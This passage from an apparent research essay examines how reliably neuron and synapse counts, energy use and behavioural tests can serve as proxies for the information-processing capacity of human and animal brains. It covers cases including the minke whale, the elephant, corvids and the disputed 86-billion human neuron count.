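The whole brain had 57.5 billion neurons, of which 54.2 billion were in the cerebellum. The cortex made up 76 percent of the brain's mass but had only 3.2 billion neurons, or 5.5 percent of the total. The line for non-primate mammals predicts a similar number, 3.4 billion, for a cortex of this mass. A primate cortex of the same mass would have about 36 billion.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the stereological study took too few samples. It used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and was based on counts of at most 215 neurons per brain, which they estimate to be less than one per sampling box. Taking so few samples makes an estimate unreliable, but not obviously too high. Stereological estimates for other cetaceans are also high, at 15 billion cortical neurons for the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, and random error would not push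 them all in the same direction.

The two methods agree fairly well on the number of non-neuronal cells in the minke whale's cortex, which Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues take as evidence that the fractionator did not miss cells. However, this agreement does not rule out neurons that failed to stain. If 9.6 billion neurons had not picked up the NeuN antibody, the fractionator would have counted them as non-neuronal cells, raising the non-neuronal total by only about 8 percent.

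The best support for the lower figure is that it fits the trend in the whale's hoofed relatives. Until someone counts the neurons of more whales, an estimator should use 3.2 billion but allow that the true number may be up to four times higher. The dispute matters much less for the whole brain, because the higher cortical figure would raise the total only from 57 billion to 67 billion.

### How well do we know the human number?

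Before 2009, textbooks usually put the human brain at 100 billion neurons, without citing a source. Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues used the fractionator on the brains of four men and reported an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion (*Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, 2009). About 16 billion of these neurons were in the cortex.

Goriely (2025), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that four brains cannot support such a precise figure. Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, worked out the four individual counts from the published mean, spread and range: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then calculated how far the average of four brains might be from the average for all men:

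margin of error = t × s ÷ √n = 3.182 × 8.1 ÷ √4 ≈ 13 billion

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains, and t is a multiplier that is larger for smaller samples. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is about 73 billion to 99 billion neurons. If the counts follow a bell curve, the same four brains give a wider 95 percent range for the next man's brain, about 57 billion to 115 billion.

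The only other whole-brain human data that Goriely found came from Lent's group, which used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 with no cognitive impairment. The average was 67.3 billion, with a standard deviation of 4.6 billion and a confidence interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch. Lent shared the brain masses with Goriely, so it is possible to calculate the density for each woman:

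| Brain mass (g) | Neurons (billions) | Neurons per gram (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,014 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| 1,289 | 72.1 | 55.9 |
| 1,364 | 67.3 | 49.3 |
| 1,386 | 62.1 | 44.8 |
| 1,403 | 63.3 | 45.1 |

The highest number of neurons per gram among these brains is about 1.6 times the lowest. Goriely sees no clear relation between brain mass and number of neurons. The heavier brains tended to have fewer neurons, with a correlation of about −0.75, but in a sample of five a correlation that strong could easily be due to chance. The lightest brain also strongly affects the correlation.

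Goriely considers several explanations for the gap in neuron number between the men and the women. One is that the men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 g against 1,291 g. If neuron number were proportional to brain mass, scaling the women's average to the men's brain mass would raise it to 78.6 billion and remove more than half the gap. But the data from the five women don't support that assumption. Other possible explanations are age, sex, and systematic differences in how the two research groups prepared and dissected the brains.

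Castro-Fonseca and colleagues provide better evidence on age and sex, at least for the cortex. They counted cells in the cortical grey matter of 32 men and 11 women aged 25 to 87, leaving out the inner part of the temporal lobe. The mean was 10.2 billion neurons (standard deviation 1.7 billion), with a confidence interval of about half a billion either way. Men averaged 10.3 billion and women 10.0 billion, which is not a significant difference, and the number did not fall with age.

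This result makes age and sex less likely explanations for the gap in the whole-brain totals, but it does not cover the cerebellum, where most of the brain's neurons are. The cortical figure is also lower than the usual 16 billion, largely because the usual figure includes more tissue. Azevedo and colleagues counted 12.4 billion neurons in the grey matter alone, including the inner temporal lobe.

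Two researchers with experience in cell counting replied to Goriely. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure, stressing how hard it is to obtain and process human brains after death, but recommends using neuron estimates cautiously. The blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (Darwinian Conservatism, 2026) describes Christopher von Bartheld's reply. He accepts that it would be absurd to say that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but considers approximate figures and ranges worth having. He thinks the number varies with sex, age, brain mass and life history.

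Goriely is right that the data do not justify "86 billion" as a precise average for humanity. Narrowing the interval would require a larger set of whole-brain counts, and neither reply includes one. Disagreement between counting methods adds to the uncertainty. Herculano-Houzel notes that stereological estimates of 21 to 26 billion neurons in the cortex and 101 billion in the cerebellum would put the human total above 120 billion.

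The dispute has little effect on an estimate of computing power, though. Using 67 billion neurons instead of 86 billion lowers the result by 22 percent, and using 120 billion raises it by 40 percent. A threefold error in any other factor would change the result much more.

Goriely also worries that researchers have built scaling laws on such numbers. Errors in the counts have a fairly small effect on these laws, because the laws cover very large differences between species. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, so a 28 percent error in the human count would change an exponent fitted to the two species by only about 0.05. Small samples are a bigger problem for claims about single species, since the elephant, brown bear and minke whale counts each come from one animal.

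### Differences between individuals

A rule that holds across species may not hold within a species. Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, tested this in Mozambique tilapia, a fish that grows more slowly in crowded conditions. They raised fish of the same age in tanks of 15, 30, 60 or 120, then examined ten fish from each group size at 5 months and another ten at 12 months. The 80 brains varied 9-fold in mass and 28-fold in number of neurons.

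Across the tanks, larger fish had larger brains with more neurons. Among fish of the same age from the same tank, larger fish had larger brain structures, but with one exception these did not contain more neurons. Slow-growing fish examined at 12 months had more than twice as many neurons as fast-growing fish that had reached the same brain mass in 5 months.

Groups of ten fish are small for detecting a correlation, although they were large enough to show that bigger fish had bigger brains. Fish also keep producing neurons as adults, so growing conditions may have a weaker effect in mammals. The finding within tanks has more support in other species, because Teles and colleagues cite studies of 19 mice and 66 chickens that found the same thing. Selective breeding can still change brain size and the number of neurons together, as *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*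 reports in guppies.

The human evidence is mixed. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found that heavier lobes of the cortex tended to have more neurons, and they take this as a sign that bigger brains do too. But the men's brains in their study were 15 percent heavier than the women's and had almost the same number of cortical neurons. So even if bigger brains do tend to have more neurons, brain mass is too weak a guide to estimate one person's neuron count.

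### Which rule to apply

If someone has counted the species' neurons, the estimator should use that count. If not, the best substitute is a rule for the animal's own group. The table gives the number of neurons in the whole brain as a function of brain mass M, in grams. The formulas for primates, artiodactyls and other mammals are the lines in Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, solved for the number of neurons. The rodent formula uses Herculano-Houzel's exponent and her figure of 12 billion neurons for a 1,500 g rodent brain. The errors are rough judgements, guided by how far the counted species fall from the rules.

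| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Error to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | Factor of 1.4 |
| Other primates | 124 million × M^0.885 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Rodents | 107 million × M^0.645 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Artiodactyls and whales | 71 million × M^0.776 | Factor of 2 |
| Other non-primate mammals | 101 million × M^0.775 | Factor of 2, or 4 for an unusual species |
| Large parrots and crows | 150 million × M | Factor of 2 |

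For a 1 g brain, the rodent and primate rules give similar estimates, 107 million and 124 million neurons respectively. The estimates differ by a factor of 3.5 at 100 g and nearly 7 at 1,500 g, so choosing the right group matters most for large brains. Even a sensible choice can give a large error. For the African elephant's 4.6 kg brain, the formula for other non-primate mammals gives about 70 billion neurons, less than a third of the number counted.

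To estimate the number of neurons in the cortex, it is safer to use an equation for the cortex than to take a fifth of the brain's total. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use 27 million × M^0.933 for primates and 25 million × M^0.600 for artiodactyls and whales, where M is again the mass of the whole brain. The primate equation gives 25 billion cortical neurons for a human brain, compared with a count of 16 billion, so an error of a factor of 1.5 to 2 is reasonable. For whales, the error should be a factor of 4 upwards until the two counting methods agree.

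An estimate for an individual animal or person should use the species' average neuron count, without adjusting for that individual's brain mass. For humans, the average is about 86 billion neurons, with a reasonable range of 57 to 115 billion.

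## Testing the assumption that all neurons contribute equally

A neuron count measures processing capacity only if one neuron is worth about as much as another. The average-neuron assumption holds that neurons in different regions, individuals or species contribute equally to processing. Taken literally it is false, because neurons differ enormously in size and in how many inputs they have. Most comparisons need only a weaker version. If a brain has n₁ neurons of one type that each contribute w₁, n₂ of another type that each contribute w₂, and so on, then

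total contribution = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … = N × average w

where N is the total number of neurons. An estimator can compare two brains by N alone if the average w is the same in both. That will be true if each type of neuron contributes the same amount in both species and both brains have the same mix of types.

### Granule cells and pyramidal cells

Nearly all of the 69 billion neurons in the human cerebellum are granule cells, which have only a handful of inputs each, whereas pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex, have thousands. This difference greatly affects estimates of the number of synapses. Multiplying all 86 billion neurons in the brain by 10,000 synapses each gives 8.6 × 10^14, but applying the same figure only to the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum gives 1.7 × 10^14, a fifth as many. With four inputs each, the granule cells add less than 0.3 trillion. The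 Purkinje cells, which receive the granule cells' signals, can have 100,000 synapses or more, but a human has only tens of millions of these cells, so they add a few trillion synapses, or about 2 percent.

For most pairs of mammals, excluding the cerebellum barely changes a comparison of neuron counts, because the ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons is usually similar. Loomba and colleagues (2022) report in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* that the human cortex has 1,000 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex, and the ratio for whole brains is about 1,200. But an elephant has three times as many neurons as a human when the cerebellum is included, and only roughly a third as many when it is excluded (about 6 billion to the human's 17 billion). A minke whale has two-thirds as many neurons as a human with the cerebellum and a fifth as many without it.

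Neuron counts used to estimate computation should arguably include the cerebellum. Hofman points to clinical and experimental evidence that it works closely with the cortex and has an important role in thought and emotion. The elephant's extra cerebellar neurons may help it control its trunk and interpret the trunk's sensations, and an estimate of operations per second should include that processing. However, it is still hard to defend counting a granule cell as equal to a pyramidal cell.

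The mix of neuron types within the cortex also differs between species. Interneurons are cells with local connections, and most of them inhibit other neurons. They make up 30 percent of neurons in human temporal cortex and 12 percent in the mouse's, according to *Of mice and men*. Loomba and colleagues used three-dimensional electron microscopy to compare samples of mouse, macaque and human cortex. They found that the share of inhibitory input to human pyramidal cells did not rise in proportion to the extra interneurons. Many of the additional connections are between interneurons. In the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Silence for thought*, Loomba says the network between interneurons expanded almost tenfold.

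The function of these additional connections is unknown, but they have little effect on a neuron count. If only pyramidal cells mattered, 70 percent of the human count and 88 percent of the mouse count would remain, which would change the ratio between the two species by a factor of less than 1.3.

The assumption that all neurons contribute equally is best supported when only pyramidal cells are compared. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* finds that their types and electrical properties are remarkably consistent across marsupial and placental mammals, although their dendrites, the branches that receive signals, are longer in most large-brained species. McMurray (2021), in *The Elephant's Special Neurons*, reports that an elephant's pyramidal cells have the same total dendrite length as a primate's, despite their unusual shape. McMurray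 infers that the two can process the same amount of information, but that depends on how many synapses the dendrites carry and how often those synapses are active.

### Synapses and brain volume

If signals at synapses are what matter, an estimator may not need to count neurons. Brain volume would be enough if synapse density, the number of synapses per cubic millimetre, were the same in every species. A few studies from 1967 onwards, cited in *In the Light of Evolution*, suggested that it is.

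*Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (2005) derives this constancy from a theory in which brains are laid out to keep signal delays short. In the theory, the volume of the cortex, G, is proportional to the volume of its synapses. With N neurons, n synapses per neuron and a fixed volume v for each synapse, the steps are:

1. G is proportional to N × n × v.
2. Synapse density, N × n ÷ G, is therefore proportional to 1/v, which is constant.
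3. Neuron density, N ÷ G, is proportional to 1/n, so neurons with more synapses are more thinly spread.
4. Neuron density falls roughly as the cube root of brain volume across mammals, so n rises as the cube root.

On this theory, a brain with 1,000 times the volume has a tenth of the neuron density and ten times as many synapses per neuron.

Two larger surveys broadly agree. Sherwood, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution*, stained a synaptic protein in two cortical areas from 25 primate species. Brain mass varied 500-fold, but synapse density varied only 1.9-fold, around an average of 256 million per cubic millimetre. Synapses per neuron ranged from 671 in a tarsier to 5,081 in a human, and the human values were only moderately above the trend for brain size.

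Karl, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of Mitochondria and Synapses in the Primary Visual Cortex of Mammals*, used electron microscopy to study synapses in 18 species, from a mouse to an elephant with a brain 12,000 times as heavy. They found no significant trend in synapse density with brain mass. The number of synapses per neuron rose as brain mass to the power of 0.30, close to the power of 1/3 that the theory predicts.

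Their data are also relevant to the puzzle of the cow and the chimpanzee, whose brains weigh about the same. Karl and colleagues did not examine a cow, but they found almost the same synapse density in a manatee with a 350 g brain (771,000 per square millimetre of slice) and a chimpanzee with a 408 g brain (800,000). If visual cortex is typical of the rest, the number of synapses does not explain why chimpanzees and manatees behave so differently.

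However, both surveys used very few brains, usually one per species, and a count from a flat slice depends on the size of the synapses as well as their density, because a slice is more likely to cut through a large synapse than a small one. Sherwood and colleagues correct for this in their own electron microscope data by dividing the count per unit area by the typical length of a synapse. Karl and colleagues did not, on the grounds that synapse length varied little between species. But the mouse had the shortest synapses in their sample, at 262 nanometres, compared with 352 in the human. Applying the correction to their figures gives

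mouse: 870,000 ÷ 0.000262 mm ≈ 3.3 billion synapses per cubic millimetre

human: 673,000 ÷ 0.000352 mm ≈ 1.9 billion synapses per cubic millimetre

so the mouse has about 1.7 times the human density.

Three-dimensional electron microscopy avoids this problem and shows a larger difference. The table gives the number of synapses per cubic micrometre, from *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025), *Tracing nerve fibers with volume electron microscopy to quantitatively analyze brain connectivity* (2024) and *Three-dimensional synaptic organization of the human hippocampal CA1 field*.

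| Tissue | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 0.41 (entorhinal), 0.49 (temporal, layer 3) | 1.08 (somatosensory, layer 3), 1.80 (somatosensory, layer 1) |
| Hippocampus, CA1 field | 0.67 on average | 1.72 to 2.53, depending on layer |

The two layer 3 figures differ by a factor of 2.2, though that comparison is rough because the cortical samples come from different areas. The hippocampal figures differ by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Synapse density therefore isn't constant from mouse to human, but it varies less than neuron density, which differs more than fivefold. If mice have three times the human synapse density throughout the brain, a human brain with 2,800 times the volume has only about 930 times as many synapses. Volume looks safer as a proxy among primates, where neither Sherwood and colleagues' staining nor their smaller electron microscope sample showed a significant trend.

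The evidence that synapses per neuron rise with brain size is even weaker. UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice* describes work by Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues, who reconstructed synapses on matching types of neuron in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. The macaque neurons had two to five times fewer synapses. A macaque's brain is roughly 200 times as heavy as a mouse's, so the trend in Karl and colleagues predicts about five times more. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict, because Wildenberg's group examined identified cells in one layer while Karl and colleagues divided all the synapses in a slice by all the neurons. Those differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of tenfold or more.

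For the human brain, at least, we can estimate the total number of synapses without settling this. By Hofman's figures, cortical grey matter is about half of the brain's volume, or 700,000 cubic millimetres. That volume would hold 1.8 × 10^14 synapses at the average density in Sherwood and colleagues, and 3.4 × 10^14 at the highest three-dimensional figure above. This is 11,000 to 21,000 for each of the 16 billion cortical neurons, well above the 5,081 that Sherwood and colleagues report. Their ratio implies at least 38,000 neurons per cubic millimetre where they sampled, compared with an average of 23,000 for 16 billion neurons in that volume of grey matter. A reasonable estimate is 10,000 synapses per cortical neuron, give or take a factor of two.

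Counting synapses instead of neurons still assumes that each unit contributes equally, and synapses also differ. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, notes that synapses in one area of one animal's cortex can differ in size by a factof about 30, although the average size of excitatory synapses is roughly the same in every species. Comparing species requires only that the averages be equal, but synapses may differ in important ways other than size. In layer 5 of the human temporal cortex, excitatory synapses hold larger stores of signalling molecules than researchers have reported in other species, according to *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (2025). Larger stores might let them keep signalling for longer.

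### Distance and conduction speed

Even with equal numbers of neurons and synapses, signals may take longer to get around one brain than another. Dicke and Roth (2015) propose that this helps to explain why elephants and whales, with billions of cortical neurons, seem to them less intelligent than apes. Among mammals, they found that intelligence was best matched by a combination of four factors: the number of cortical neurons, neuron packing density, the distance between neurons, and the speed at which axons conduct signals. They call the result "general information processing capacity". The time one neuron takes to affect another is

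delay = distance ÷ conduction speed + time to cross the synapse

and the last term is roughly constant among mammals. Dense packing shortens the distance. Thick axons with a thick sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator, raise the speed.

Packing density and distance are one factor, because the average spacing of neurons is roughly the inverse cube root of their density. Human cortical neurons, at 25,700 per cubic millimetre, are about 34 micrometres apart. Those of elephants and whales, at 7,000 per cubic millimetre, are about 52 micrometres apart. A nearly fourfold difference in density makes neighbouring neurons only about 1.5 times as far apart. Mouse neurons are only 19 micrometres apart, so on this factor alone mice would rank above humans, elephants and whales.

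The long connections between regions cause more delay. A signal travelling at 5 metres per second takes 20 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres. Axons can be much faster. The Scientist's *How is information transmitted in large animals* gives an average of 100 metres per second for the motor neurons that control muscles. But fast axons are thick, and a brain that used them everywhere would need far more room for its wiring.

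Signals take longer to travel between distant neurons in larger primate brains because the axons are longer but not much faster. *In the Light of Evolution* estimates that the average length of axons in the white matter of a primate cortex grows as the 0.242 power of the number of cortical neurons, while their average thickness, which affects signal speed, hardly changes. With ten times as many neurons, the average axon is about 1.75 times as long, so its signals take about 75 percent longer to arrive. The number of neurons that send an axon into the white matter grows only as the 0.841 power, or about sevenfold in this example, so a smaller fraction of neurons has long-range connections. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (Caminiti et al., 2009) measured axons in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the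 brain. These axons were slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques, but no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. A human brain is over three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's and about 1.5 times as wide, so signals take about 1.5 times as long to cross it.

Dicke and Roth rank humans highest in information-processing capacity, followed by the great apes and then monkeys. They put whales and elephants much lower because of their thin cortex, sparse neurons and slowly conducting axons. But crows and parrots have small, numerous and tightly packed pallial neurons, which they suggest might explain high intelligence in such small brains.

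The proposal produces a ranking, with no number attached, because it has no formula for weighing one factor against another. In some cases it doesn't settle even the ranking. Take an elephant, with 5.6 billion cortical neurons at 7,000 per cubic millimetre, and a raven, with at most 2.2 billion pallial neurons (its whole-brain total) at about 150,000. These are three simple ways to combine the figures, assuming equal conduction speeds:

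| Measure | Elephant ÷ raven | Human ÷ elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Number of neurons ÷ spacing | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| Number of neurons × density | 0.12 | 10.5 |

The human scores three to ten times as high as the elephant, depending on the measure, and the elephant ranks above the raven on some measures but below it on others. Dicke and Roth chose their factors because they fit existing judgements of intelligence, and four factors can fit a short list of animal groups fairly easily. A stronger test would fix the formula in advance and apply it to species that nobody had yet ranked.

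Conduction delay also affects how quickly an animal can think more than it affects operations per second. A long axon can carry many spikes at once, one behind another, so a 20-millisecond delay need not reduce the number of spikes that arrive each second. It does slow any calculation in which one region needs another's output before it can continue. An estimate of FLOP/s can therefore leave out conduction delays, but a prediction of performance on a task with many successive steps has to include them.

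### Computation inside a neuron

A count of neurons or synapses also leaves out how a neuron processes its inputs before it fires. In the simplest model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how much a cortical neuron differs from this model in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021).

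Beniaguev and colleagues used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex. They fed random patterns of spikes to its synapses, recorded when the simulated cell fired, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation. These receptors respond more strongly when the surrounding membrane is already active, which lets neighbouring inputs reinforce each other. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

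The experiment is good evidence that a pyramidal cell, at least in this simulation, does more than add and compare, but it is much weaker evidence about how much more. A wider network can sometimes match a deeper one, so the number of layers does not measure complexity, and the size of any network that succeeds sets only an upper limit on what the task requires. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that had fewer than 10,000 parameters, compared with millions in the deep network. Their model had a built-in memory of recent inputs, which suggests that much of the deep network's size was used to represent the passage of time.

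Another objection is that a brain may not use everything a neuron can do. Reproducing every spike to the millisecond could take far more computation than reproducing what the spikes contribute to behaviour. But the simulation left out learning, so in that respect it may understate how much a neuron computes.

The result mainly increases the estimated difference in contribution between types of cell. A granule cell with four inputs has very little to combine, so if dendrites do much of the brain's processing, pyramidal cells do more of it than their number of synapses alone would imply. The experiment doesn't compare pyramidal cells between species, so it gives no reason to think a human's contributes more than a rat's.

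Some evidence suggests that pyramidal cells also differ between people. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, studied living temporal lobe tissue that surgeons had removed from 46 patients to reach a tumour or a source of epileptic seizures deeper in the brain. The researchers traced the dendrites of 72 neurons from 25 of the patients. Patients whose neurons had longer dendrites tended to have higher IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.51.

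The researchers also recorded spikes from 129 neurons in 31 patients. When neurons fired 20 to 40 times per second, their later spikes rose more slowly than the first. The later spikes rose at 84 percent of the first spike's speed in patients with an IQ above 100, compared with 74 percent in the other patients. In computer models of the 72 traced cells, longer dendrites made spikes start more sharply. The larger model cells could follow inputs that fluctuated up to 400 to 500 times per second, compared with about 200 for the smaller ones.

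With 25 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.51 between dendrite length and IQ runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. The researchers traced a median of only two neurons per person, and all the patients had a brain disorder, although the tissue itself looked healthy. Even if the true correlation is 0.51, dendrite length accounts for 26 percent of the variation in IQ. *What single neurons can tell us*, a commentary on the study, notes that features of single neurons explain only a minority of that variation.

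By contrast, the brain-imaging study *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* found that healthy people who scored higher on a reasoning test had less dense and less branched dendrites. Imaging infers the structure of dendrites from the movement of water in the tissue, so it may have measured something different from the length of single cells. Both results could therefore be right. Until someone reconciles them, there is no basis for adjusting an estimate of one person's brain by the quality of its neurons.

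### Energy per neuron

Energy use is a more direct check, since every signal a neuron sends uses energy. In 2011, Herculano-Houzel divided measurements of the brain's glucose use by her laboratory's neuron counts for six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Glucose use per neuron varied by only about 40 percent. The brain uses roughly 6 kilocalories per day for each billion neurons, or about 500 per day for a human brain.

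A separate estimate gives a similar result. Karl and colleagues cite evidence that energy use per unit of brain volume scales as brain size to the power of −0.15. A human brain is about 3,300 times as heavy as the mouse brain in their sample, so it should use about 0.3 times as much energy per gram. The mouse brain has about 2.6 times as many neurons per gram, so a human neuron should use about 0.8 times (0.3 × 2.6) as much energy as a mouse neuron. For the cortex alone, where neuron density falls more steeply with brain size, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.6 to 2.2.

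If a signal at a synapse uses about the same energy in every species, equal energy per neuron means a similar number of signals per neuron each second. Neurons with more synapses would then have to use each one less often. Some evidence supports this. Karl and colleagues cite work showing that the larger cortical neurons of bigger brains fire at lower average rates, and *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026) describes the human cortex as saving energy by keeping only a fraction of its neurons active at any moment. So an estimator who scales up from a mouse should not multiply by the extra synapses per neuron and also keep the mouse's signalling rate per synapse.

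Equal energy use per neuron is the best evidence for the average-neuron assumption, but it covers only averages over whole brains in two groups of mammals. Neurons also use energy to maintain themselves and to stay ready to fire, so equal energy use doesn't guarantee equal signalling, and the amount of signalling doesn't measure how useful the signals are. The same data contradict the assumption within a brain, because Herculano-Houzel found that the average neuron in the cortex uses at least ten times as much glucose as the average neuron in the cerebellum.

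Weighting neurons by that ratio is a compromise between counting the cerebellum in full and leaving it out. If each cerebellar neuron counts as a tenth of a cortical one, the human brain's 69 billion cerebellar neurons add 6.9 billion to the 16.3 billion in its cortex, for a total of 23 billion. The elephant's 251 billion add 25 billion to its 5.6 billion, for a total of 31 billion. Nobody has measured energy use per neuron in elephants, so the elephant total relies on a ratio from smaller animals. The table compares these totals with the results of other methods. Its synapse figure assumes that both cortices have the same synapse density and that the elephant's has about twice the mass.

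| What the estimator counts | Elephant ÷ human |
|---|---|
| All neurons, equally | 3.0 |
| Synapses in the cortex | About 2 |
| All neurons, weighted by energy use | At most 1.3 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 0.34 |

The choice of unit can thus change the answer ninefold for the same neuron counts. The elephant is an extreme case because of its huge cerebellum. Primates have similar proportions of cortical and cerebellar neurons, so treating neurons as equal when comparing two primates probably causes an error of no more than a factor of two or three.

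## Checking the proxy against animal and human performance

An elephant's estimated processing capacity ranges from a third to three times a human's, depending on the unit counted, and we can't tell from anatomy which unit is right. Behaviour might help us choose, because if one measure of the brain predicts what animals can do and the others don't, that is a reason to prefer it.

To test a measure, researchers give many species the same task, score each species, and fit an equation such as

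score = a + b × log(brain size) + c × log(body mass) + error

If b is clearly positive and c is close to zero, absolute brain size predicts the score. If b is positive and c is negative, brain size relative to body size predicts it. Replacing brain size with neuron number tests neuron number in the same way.

Shared ancestry complicates these tests. Suppose ten monkey species with large brains pass a test and ten rodent species with small brains fail it. Any other difference between monkeys and rodents would explain the result just as well, so the twenty species don't count as twenty independent pieces of evidence. Researchers therefore use phylogenetic regression to test whether brain size predicts performance after accounting for the similarity expected between close relatives. A parameter, λ, sets how strongly relatedness counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Willemet objects that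 these corrections cannot fix comparisons between groups whose brains are organized differently.

Tasks can also favour some bodies and senses over others. An obvious case is a latch that suits paws better than hooves. A less obvious one is an experiment described in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025), in which three primate species watched people do sleight-of-hand tricks. The animals only had to predict the outcome, yet their performance depended on how well their species can oppose its thumbs.

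Finally, most studies have few species and many possible measures. *Whatever you want* calls inconsistent results "the rule, not the exception" in research on primate brains, and notes that body size accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in primate brain size. Controlling for body size leaves less than a tenth of that variation, so modest errors in body mass can change a study's result.

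### Primates and self-control

In 2007, Robert Deaner and three colleagues compared measures of the brain with a score of general ability for each primate genus. The score pooled results from many earlier experiments. Some tested reversal learning, in which an animal must change its choice after the experimenter switches which option earns food. Others tested memory for where food was hidden. Absolute brain size predicted the scores much better than EQ did.

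Deaner thought that some correction for body size was probably necessary, but that it was "almost certainly a mistake" to control for it completely, according to an account by Grand Valley State University, his employer. Without any correction, it would be hard to explain why men have larger brains than women but not consistently higher IQs. He also said that the team had too few species to settle the question.

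Evan MacLean and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2014, with 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes their two tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. It failed if it searched the old place. In the cylinder task, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and social group size was a poor one.

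The result looks less general when the species are split by group. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed the A-not-B scores and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance (one in three). The relationship with brain size was significant in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not in the other mammals (p = 0.71). The analysis included only three bird species. On the cylinder task, MacLean and colleagues found a relationship outside the primates, so the results for non-primates differ between the two tasks.

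*The comparative science of "self-control"* also expresses doubt that the tasks reveal much about the evolution of self-control. Resisting the urge to reach for something is much easier than turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, so a species could do well on the cylinder task and still be unable to wait for the larger reward.

### Small brains that match apes

Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, are a problem for using absolute brain size as a proxy for information-processing capacity. Kabadayi and colleagues gave three corvid species the cylinder task and reported the result in the title of their 2016 paper, *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains*. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 g, nearly thirty times as much as a raven's (about 14 g).

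*Bird brains*, a commentary on the result, and *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* both explain it by the dense packing of bird neurons, but this is only a partial explanation. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, while the primate scaling rule predicts about 7 billion in a chimpanzee's cortex. Counting neurons therefore shrinks the gap from nearly thirtyfold to about sixfold. The chimpanzee may still be cleverer than the raven in ways this task can't reveal, because the task can't rank two species that both almost always pass.

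Results from other birds raise doubts about the cylinder task itself. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* found strong performance in a songbird far smaller than a raven. Parrots can wait longer for a better reward than most animals, and a macaw has more neurons than a raven, yet parrots did so poorly on the task that one paper was titled *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* If the task is a poor measure for parrots, it may also be poor for other species, including those whose scores fit the brain-size rule.

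*Neurons And Intelligence*, a Slate Star Codex blog post, describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts that tried to avoid relying on one task. People rated the intelligence shown in lists of bird and primate behaviours without knowing which animal each list described. They judged birds to be about as intelligent as primates with similar numbers of neurons. Hiding the animals' identities is a good way to remove prejudice about particular animals, but the ratings still measure what people find impressive and depend on which behaviours researchers had looked for and recorded.

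### Carnivores and a puzzle box

In carnivores, relative brain size has predicted problem-solving success better than absolute brain size. In one study, which *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites among the evidence for the brain-size hypothesis, researchers gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a steel-mesh box with food inside, scaled to the animal's body size. Forty-nine animals (35 percent) opened it. Bears did best, with 9 of 13 succeeding, while none of the five mongooses did. Successful animals got faster with practice, which suggests they were learning the solution and not just using force.

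In the best-fitting model, the effect of brain volume was 8.5 (with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 16.3) and that of body mass was −4.6 (−9.2 to −0.2), both on logarithmic scales. Since 4.6 ÷ 8.5 is 0.54, this is the same as predicting success from

brain volume ÷ body mass^0.54

The exponent lies between Jerison's 2/3 and the 0.27 that van Schaik and colleagues found in primates, but the intervals are too wide to rule out either. Without body mass in the model, the effect of brain volume fell to 1.4, with an interval that included zero. A test on primates and a test on carnivores have thus supported different measures.

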